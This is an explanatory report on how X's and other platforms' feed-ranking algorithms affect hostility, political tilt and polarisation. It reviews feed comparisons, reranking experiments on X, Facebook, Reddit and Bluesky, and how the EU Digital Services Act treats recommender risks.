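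Replies seem to be the main reason. Epstein explained in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to object. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an announcement from the university institute that helped fund the study, reports more broadly that users engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein's description supports that only for replies, which made up 6.8% of interactions.

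A rough calculation shows how such a small share could matter. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. If 6.8% of interactions are replies and all the others are likes, the average contributions to the score are

replies: 0.068 × 13.5 ≈ 0.92

likes: 0.932 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47

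Replies would then make up about two-thirds of the total. Their real share was probably lower, because reposts counted for more than likes. Nobody outside the company knows whether X still used these weights in autumn 2024.

Giving replies a high weight may be justified. Li and Gao class replying as a slow, thoughtful response because it takes more effort than a click. In their collection of posts about the 2024 election, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with posts linking to credible sources, compared with 33.0% for posts that had the same total engagement but linked to unreliable sources. Cutting the weight of replies might therefore reduce quarrels but also make posts linking to credible sources less visible.

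The clash with users' values was also more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, the researchers wrote in Stuff, a technology magazine. They think this is because Democrats object more strongly to the posts they reply to, which gives the software more misleading signals. But the study was observational, and Epstein told 404 Media that X may contain more right-wing posts for Democrats to object to.

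### Ranking by what users say they want

One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they value. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they already had. They gave each of a user's roughly twenty posts a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see more like it. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

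The feed ranked by readers' stated preferences was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. For example, if a Democrat's feed of twenty posts had three insulting Republicans, which she liked, and three insulting Democrats, which she disliked, ranking by her stated preferences would remove only the insults to Democrats. Her feed would have half as many insults and be more pleasant, but it would also be more of an echo chamber. Readers' views of the two parties were not measurably different after this feed than after Twitter's.

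This may have more to do with party politics than with stated preferences. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may favour their own race out of habit and regret it when asked, whereas many partisans favour their own party on purpose.

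Many posts in the simulation tied because there were only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity. This small change greatly reduced the amplification of hostile posts compared with both of Twitter's feeds, without showing people more posts from their own side. The simulation had only twenty posts per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, whereas a platform could search thousands for civil posts from the other side. Later experiments have tested related ideas by re-ranking real users' live feeds.

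### The advantage of the right

Efstratiou and colleagues used the data from Milli's study to ask why right-leaning accounts gain from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 each account reached in the chronological and ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed and left-leaning ones fewer, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Musk gained the most, with posts appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The accounts that lost the most included the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*.

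The researchers then estimated how several characteristics of an account were related to its gain or loss. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained far more than others, and accounts whose posts stirred up conflict also gained. After the researchers accounted for these factors, verification and other features of the posts, right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost ground, so these factors do not fully explain the difference between the sides.

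The result is evidence that the software did not simply select conservative accounts and promote them, but readers still saw more right-wing accounts. This may be partly because right-leaning accounts posted more agitating material (30% of their posts, against 22% for left-leaning accounts) and Musk interacted with 99 of them, when chance would have predicted 48. Cause and effect are uncertain, because Musk may have replied to accounts that the ranking had already made prominent.

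In this sample, ranking did not separate participants' feeds along political lines. The accounts shown to participants with the same politics overlapped less in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This fits the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which the ranked feed also contained a larger share of posts from the other side. On X, though, the extra posts from the other side may come mostly from its most provocative members.

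Two later studies also found that X's algorithm favoured the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the chronological and ranked feeds of several hundred Americans in summer 2023. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts, which were more common in both, rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The drop in news posts was by far the largest of these changes, but it has attracted less attention than the political shift.

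*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used software instead of volunteers. The study ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, whose demographics and political views were based on census and survey data. It read each post and chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Each account browsed both feeds every day, and together they recorded over 200,000 views of posts. The table shows how much the ranking amplified each kind of post relative to the chronological feed.

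| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

The 39.2% increase in toxic posts looks large partly because such posts are rare. From a base of 3.9%, it amounts to about 1.5 extra toxic posts per hundred, with a wide margin of error, whereas polarising posts increased by about 4.5 per hundred. The changes of −4.0%, −6.1% and −1.4% are all indistinguishable from no change.

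The ranking increased right-leaning posts about equally for both kinds of account, so it was not just giving each side what it liked. The large increase in toxic posts for left-leaning accounts resembles Epstein and colleagues' finding about Democrats, but their explanation does not fully fit here because these accounts never replied to anything. The software may have learned from real users with similar tastes, or posts from strangers, which only the ranked feed draws on, may have been more toxic than posts from the accounts that left-leaning personas followed.

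The researchers also changed the age, apparent gender or location of some accounts while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. On average, these changes made no clear difference, though they seemed to have opposite effects for different personas.

Such software is cheap to run and easy to control, but it is a questionable substitute for real users. The researchers told the model to do something active at least once every five posts, which is far more often than most people do. All the accounts were also new, so X had only a few weeks of behaviour to learn from.

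### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the research covered here, only Gauthier and colleagues tested how X's own ranking affects opinions over several weeks. They worked without the company's help, paying people to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one. The polling firm YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

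The study has two experiments. One tests switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed, and the other tests switching it off for people who started on the ranked feed, as the 2020 Facebook experiment did.

| Outcome | Started chronological: stayed | Started chronological: switched on | Started ranked: stayed | Started ranked: switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
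| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed a dislike of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on every measure. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention but large for seven weeks of a different feed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect. Over 3,700 people started with it on, so this estimate is fairly precise, and a shift back of the same size would have been easy to detect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

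People who switched on the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the feed's effect builds up and then levels off, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed shows people posts by strangers, including conservative activists. Some people follow those activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching it off led to no significant change. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.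 Turning the algorithm off would therefore not have returned these people to their old feed.

If this is right, it could explain the null result of the 2020 Facebook experiment, because the chronological feed would have preserved any influence that the ranking had already had on whom people followed. It may also explain why quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, since quitting stops people seeing posts from the accounts they followed, as well as removing the ranking.

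The findings on X don't show that Facebook's ranking changed anyone's politics. Most people's Facebook friends are people they know, so a ranking has less influence over whom they befriend, and nobody has shown that Facebook's ranking had the same tilt as X's. No participant on X switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that the effect lasts is inferred from two different groups of people and from the accounts they followed.

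The main weakness of the experiment is that the people who could switch the algorithm on had all deliberately avoided it. They were older and more educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the findings, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. Someone who insists on controlling their own feed may react differently to losing that control. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure of this. About 15% of participants admitted that they did not keep to their assigned feed most of the time, which would tend to make the estimates too small.

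The lack of an effect on affective polarisation is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that participants thought worse of the other side after reading ranked posts. Milli and colleagues asked how one post had just made participants feel, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked about the parties in general, weeks later. Most adults have long-standing, stable feelings about parties, but they have had less time to settle on an opinion about a prosecution in that month's news. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that a feed can change people's opinions on an issue without making them dislike their opponents more.

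### Hate speech after the change of owner

Complaints about hateful content on X grew after Musk took over in October 2022 and loosened moderation. In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Daniel Hickey and colleagues examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. They found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all increased. The researchers said they could not attribute the rise to any particular policy, and it had begun shortly before the sale.

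Their study counts the hateful posts on the site, which is only weak evidence of how often the ranking showed them to anyone. The difference matters particularly on X because Musk's stated policy, which Efstratiou and colleagues quote, was "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". Under such a policy, hateful posts could become more common while fewer people saw them. Hickey and colleagues also found that likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests that their reach didn't fall sharply. But likes measure reach only indirectly, and they would also rise if the same number of viewers had become more approving.

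The comparisons of the two feeds do measure what the ranking showed people, but they measured anger, rudeness or hostility towards a party, none of which is the same as hateful content. The closest category is Morosini and colleagues' "polarising" posts, which set political, religious, racial or sexual groups against each other in moral terms. X's ranking amplified these by about a third. The researchers did not report results separately for each type of group, and in the weeks around a presidential election most of the posts may well have been about Democrats and Republicans.

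### X's current ranking model

X has since replaced the model that all these studies examined. It published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the new model as a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. The basic formula is still a weighted sum of predicted actions.

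X has changed its weights in ways that directly concern hostile posts. Li and Gao report that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 in the figures it published in August 2026. A reply now counts as much as 10 likes, down from 27. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, also announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. He said that the lack of such a boost had made the replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

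Bier later confirmed much of what Epstein and colleagues had suspected. In a response that 404 Media added to its article in August, he wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that X had known angry replies led people to see more of it. He said X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The admission is more credible than the claim of success because it counts against the company. He gave no data for the reduction and did not say how X defines ragebait.

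X's published code is not enough to establish whether its recommender system promotes hostile and political posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version released in 2025, which already used Grok for moderation, labelling and ranking. They traced each decision behind the finished feed back through about 615,000 lines of code, and at 13 points they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For instance, the code shows that a component attaches Grok's labels to every post, but it includes neither the model nor its instructions, so outsiders cannot tell why a post gets a given label. Another setting reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow to 75% by default, and X can change that value without changing the published code. X has published more since then, but even exact weights do not show which posts the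 model predicts will draw angry replies.

The feed comparisons all use data from November 2024 or earlier, so they predate both the January 2026 model and the changes to replies. Their findings about anger, hostility and the tilt to the right may no longer hold, or may hold to a different degree. The changes to replies should reduce the amplification of quarrels if Epstein and colleagues are right about its cause. Nothing X has announced would obviously reduce the advantage of accounts that Musk replies to. Researchers could run a new comparison without X's cooperation, and Milli and colleagues collected their data in about two weeks.

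## Experiments that move hostile posts down the feed

The comparisons on X show that ranking can make a feed more hostile, but they don't show how people would change if the hostile posts moved down. Researchers can now test this without a platform's permission by changing the ranking inside the user's browser. The two main experiments of this kind reduced political hostility by one or two points on a 100-point scale. The value of changes this small depends largely on effects that nobody has yet measured.

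### Reordering X in the browser

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used the method on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title. Their system worked in four steps:

1. A volunteer installs a browser extension and opens X's ranked feed.
2. The extension intercepts the posts before they appear on the screen and sends them to the researchers' server.
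3. The server picks out posts about politics or social issues, and a language model checks each one for eight kinds of hostility.
4. The server treats a post as hostile if it shows at least four of the eight, then changes the order and sends the feed back.

This delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened. The control groups had the same delay, so it cannot explain any difference in results. The eight kinds came from earlier research on threats to democracy. They are partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance, and biased evaluation of politicised facts.

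The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans. For the first three days the researchers changed nothing, and about a tenth of what participants saw counted as hostile. Over the next seven days, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. A parallel experiment added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

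People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, participants reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more when they saw more. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no change to X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

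Cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing them by 23% had effects of nearly equal size, though the cut should have had about four times the effect if feelings responded in proportion to the number of hostile posts. The added posts may have been more powerful because the researchers matched them to the participant's own politics, or the effects may have differed in size but the margins of error were too wide to show it.

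Piccardi and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments, including those on Facebook in 2020, found mixed or no effects because they changed whose posts people saw or sorted posts by date, and did not directly target polarising content. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and length.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They tested five new rankings, three from a competition they held and two of their own. Their own two use Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the tone of comments, and Jigsaw helped pay for testing them. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' normal ones, and collected data from September 2024 to February 2025.

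An asterisk in the table marks a result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | What it does | Polarisation (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
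| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about either party | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

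Add News and the ranking that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones each had a detectable benefit when analyzed individually. This doesn't show that they are better than the other three, because all five estimated effects were in the same direction and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two Perspective rankings from each other.

The ranking that demotes toxic posts uses a simple formula:

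score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

In an invented example, an angry but well-argued post scores 0.5 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity. The last two scores are halved and subtracted from the first, so the total is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. A bland post that scores 0.2, 0 and 0 has a total of 0.2 and ranks higher. If the formula counted only constructive qualities, the angry post would rank higher.

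Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to what researchers usually mean by bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to groups who normally disagree. X uses the same principle in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts. In the experiment, a language model guessed how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lower guess became the score:

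bridging score = min(Democrats' rating, Republicans' rating)

If a joke about Republicans gets 5 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans, while a report on rural hospitals gets 3 from both, the joke has the higher average (3.5 against 3) but the report has the higher bridging score (3 against 2). In the experiment, ranking by bridging score had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and was the only ranking that reduced time on X. This result is disappointing for the idea but not decisive, because the ratings were predicted by a model and the team did not systematically check them against real Democrats' and Republicans' ratings.

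### How strong the evidence is

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines feelings towards the two parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. The gap in feelings alone narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, which was just short of statistical significance. About half of the change came from people cooling towards their own party. Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier figure measures only warmth towards the other party.

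The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. That correction may be too strict, since they designed four of the five rankings specifically to reduce polarisation. There is stronger statistical evidence that users' experience got slightly worse. An index of whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or come across harmful content fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

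The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, support for political violence, or empathy with the other side. People's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Even Add News did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

In the paper's headline figures, daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X, or roughly 7%, 11% and 11% of average use in the browser. These figures may not cover all five rankings, because the paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same ones for the two Perspective rankings alone, while a simple average of all five would be −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13. Time on X rose under four of the five rankings, so X's own algorithm was apparently not keeping people on the site for as long as it could.

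By the last survey, in January, participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months, although the paper's summary mentions "six months". The three competition entries had started on Facebook only on 21 October. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, polarisation fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect may therefore come mostly from X, though the difference between these people and X users could also be due to chance.

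### Limiting extreme users

Researchers led by William Brady at Northwestern University tried reducing the influence of particular accounts on Bluesky. The network lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers controlled the whole ranking. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed that gave less weight to very frequent posters and extreme users. *Nature* published the results in 2026.

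Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based Bluesky feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also thought people in their network disliked the other party more. The diversified feed contained less toxic content and outrage than the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

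The published summaries mostly compare the new feed with the engagement-based one. A chronological feed also contained less outrage, so platforms might get much of the benefit just by no longer ranking posts by engagement. Bluesky's users lean left, so the experiment is weak evidence about platforms where the two parties argue with each other.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with the engagement-based feed underestimated how much others tolerate toxic posts. More exposure to toxicity therefore doesn't necessarily make it seem normal. Brady suspects that toxic posts often attract objections, which readers take as a sign of general disapproval.

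### What platforms and users lose

Companies have less reason to adopt a calmer feed if it costs them money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). For six weeks, their browser extension hid any text that at least three in ten people would probably call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion. It hid 7% of posts, comments and replies.

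Participants spent 1.3 minutes less a day on Facebook (a 9% fall) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made participants more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. They didn't necessarily like the posts, since they seemed to want more money to read further hateful ones, though not ones that merely contained swearing.

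On Facebook, these findings are fairly consistent with the more optimistic ones, since Stray and colleagues' rankings also reduced time spent there by a similar percentage. The results conflict on X, where hiding posts reduced engagement but most of Stray and colleagues' reordered feeds increased it. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but a one-week study of that size could easily have missed a small change.

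Hiding toxic posts may also harm the people it is meant to protect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid such posts from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random non-toxic posts from another group had no such effect. Loneliness also increased, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users and fewer by big accounts. The researchers suggest that filtering cut people off from what those around them were arguing about.

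This effect is over five times the size of Stray and colleagues' pooled effect on polarisation, but it comes from one small study. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being under the ranking that moved toxic posts down, and their estimate is precise enough to make a fall of 0.15 very unlikely. They left the posts available further down the feed and asked about cheerfulness and rest instead of clinical symptoms. If the harm is real, platforms might avoid it by demoting toxic posts without removing them.

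### Whether such small effects matter

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the median to about the 49th percentile of polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect with about three years of the average rise in American polarisation, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs with two and a half. These comparisons make the effects sound larger than they are, because polarisation rises by only about 0.6 degrees a year, while the standard deviation between individuals is 35 degrees.

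Small average changes can still matter in a large population. Suppose polarisation follows a bell curve among 200 million people and everyone's score falls by 0.027 standard deviations. The number of people more than two standard deviations above the original average would drop by about 6%, or about 280,000 people. But this assumes the most polarised people change as much as everyone else.

Stray and colleagues argue that a ranking can reach every user and run indefinitely. In a review they cite, other attempts to reduce polarisation had a larger average effect, 5.4 degrees, but most were one-off exercises that are hard to repeat with millions of people.

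That argument suggests the effect could last, but not that it would keep growing. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 degrees after a week, and Stray and colleagues found one of 1.5 degrees after several months. The experiments tested different changes, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the effect builds up. Stray and colleagues think users had finished adjusting by the last survey.

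The effect might be larger if everyone's feed changed, because people would then write differently too. There is some evidence for this. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%, the toxicity of what those people wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. That is a fall of 0.34 to 0.41% in toxicity written for each 1% cut in toxicity seen. If those cleaner posts then made other people's posts cleaner in the same proportion, and so on, the total cut would be

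1 / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 1.5 to 1 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7 times the original one

On these assumptions, spillovers would raise an effect of 0.027 to about 0.04 or 0.05, which is still small. The calculation leaves out politicians and professional creators, who might change their behaviour much more if hostility stopped bringing them an audience. The case for a large effect depends mostly on them and has not been tested.

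The benefit of a small reduction in dislike is also unclear. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for political violence, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to violence.

### Who takes part

Stray and colleagues screened about 255,000 people to get their sample. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer and agree to let researchers record their feeds for months. People who accept these conditions may react differently from those who refuse. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 completed the last survey, but dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not cause the results.

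The desktop requirement could also make the effects look too small. Participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension could not rerank the feeds on their phones. A ranking that covered phones too might have a larger effect. However, Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, where they spent about 44 minutes a day on average, and still found a shift of only about two degrees. They also included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so the effect on all X users would probably be smaller.

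### Who decides which posts are hostile

Each of these rankings requires someone to define a good or bad post. Piccardi and colleagues include opposition to bipartisanship in their definition, though it can be reasonable if the other party proposes something terrible. They found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, but a rule can affect both parties equally and still disadvantage dissidents or minorities. A Rohingya user's angry post about the army's killings might score high for moral outrage, while an official's calm denial of them would not.

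The software also makes mistakes. Before the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. They could correct these errors because they looked for them, working in English on three American platforms with far more resources than moderators in Myanmar had.

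Brady told Kellogg Insight that his approach limits extreme users without "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". But Northwestern University says the feed also makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, which requires a judgement about content. Even a rule that only limits accounts requires someone to define an extreme user.

Platforms could instead let users decide what their feeds show. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI interviewer that helped people describe the Bluesky feed they wanted by asking about details and awkward cases. In a study of 400 people, 48% of those it interviewed preferred the resulting feed to one built from their own unaided description, while 29% preferred the unaided version. This approach gives users more say, but it might not make politics less hostile. When Milli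 and colleagues simulated ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences, the ranking mainly removed attacks on the user's own side.

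## Which of these risks the law names in the EU and China

Platforms have little commercial reason to demote hostile posts if doing so reduces the time users spend on them and their advertising income. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has therefore required the largest platforms since 2023 to look for and reduce harms that their ranking may cause. The Act treats hate speech mainly as illegal content, mentions addiction only in its preamble and does not list filter bubbles as a risk. China's rules directly forbid companies from making users addicted and require them to vary what they show, but also require recommenders to promote messages the state prefers.

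### What the Act requires

The strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, as well as large shops, app stores and pornography sites. Article 34 makes each company assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Act sorts these risks into four groups:

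1. the spread of illegal content
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression and information
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
4. negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

The Act treats the design of recommender systems as a factor that can influence any of the four risks, rather than as a separate group. It lists content moderation, advertising systems and the company's use of data as factors too. A platform therefore has to consider both how many illegal posts its moderators missed and how many people its ranking showed those posts to. Nobody has published the second figure for Facebook in Myanmar.

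Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company finds, with particular regard for freedom of expression. The options it lists include testing and adapting the recommender. The Act doesn't define a safe ranking, so one company might reduce the weight its formula gives to replies, while another keeps its formula unchanged and hires more moderators.

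Two other articles give users information and some choice. Under Article 27, all but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict characteristics such as someone's interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular posts in the country could qualify, since this version does not have to be chronological.

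The Digital Services Act also doesn't require platforms to make the feed without profiling the default, which limits that option's effect. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment started on the default ranked feed, and switching it off did not measurably change their political opinions. DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* argues that enforcement has to go beyond disclosures and defaults and influence how companies design and assess recommender systems over time.

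Under Article 40, researchers can ask platforms for public data, such as posts and the number of likes. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data for studying systemic risks. The detailed rules give examples, including records of what individual users saw and the results of companies' own experiments.

This could fill many of the gaps in the research on Facebook and YouTube. But the article gives researchers access to data, not control of the ranking, so it does not let them run new randomised experiments on a platform.

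The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties on the largest platforms. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The fine must reflect how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had committed it before.

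### Where each concern fits

The table shows where the four concerns appear in the Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble, which help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties.

| Concern | Place in the Act |
|---|---|
| Hateful content | Recital 80 names illegal hate speech as an example of illegal content. Some legal hatred may fall under non-discrimination or gender-based violence. |
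| Extreme content | Terrorist propaganda that breaks the law is illegal content. Legal extreme content can enter through civic discourse or public security. |
| Filter bubbles | No entry. The closest is freedom of information, which includes media pluralism. |
| Behavioural addiction | Recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, as a source of risk to health and well-being. |

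The Act also requires the national regulators, who meet as the European Board for Digital Services, to report every year on the most prominent risks. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, notes that the first report, published in November 2025, repeatedly mentions recommenders, which companies and civil society groups feared could promote harmful or illegal content to raise engagement. The second report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) came out in July 2026 and covers each kind of risk in more detail. Both reports mostly collect what companies and outside groups have written, so they show which risks these groups recognise but don't measure how much harm recommenders do.

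Some social media companies told the regulators that their own recommenders' design may expose users to hateful content. Some civil society groups added that ranking for engagement might amplify illegal hate speech. The Act leaves the definition of illegal hate speech to other laws. The main EU-wide definition covers race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin, but not sexual orientation, so hate speech against gay people may be illegal in one member state and legal in another. Many platforms ban such posts anyway under their own rules. On hatred of women, companies acknowledged that ranking for engagement may inadvertently amplify gender-based violence and make it seem normal.

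The Board's second report covers recommenders' role in spreading extreme content under public security, where it warns that they may amplify extremist propaganda and recruitment material before anyone flags it, particularly in a crisis. Its section on terrorist groups gives livestreaming and payments to creators as risk factors but does not list recommenders.

The regulators are wary of applying the Act to legal political speech. They write that civic discourse is not a "catch-all category" for posts that make debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that tolerating controversial opinions is part of that debate. On this reading, X's ranking would not create a systemic risk just by favouring angry posts about the other party. The Commission would presumably have to show that the ranking damaged public debate or elections, which the experiments on X and Facebook do not establish.

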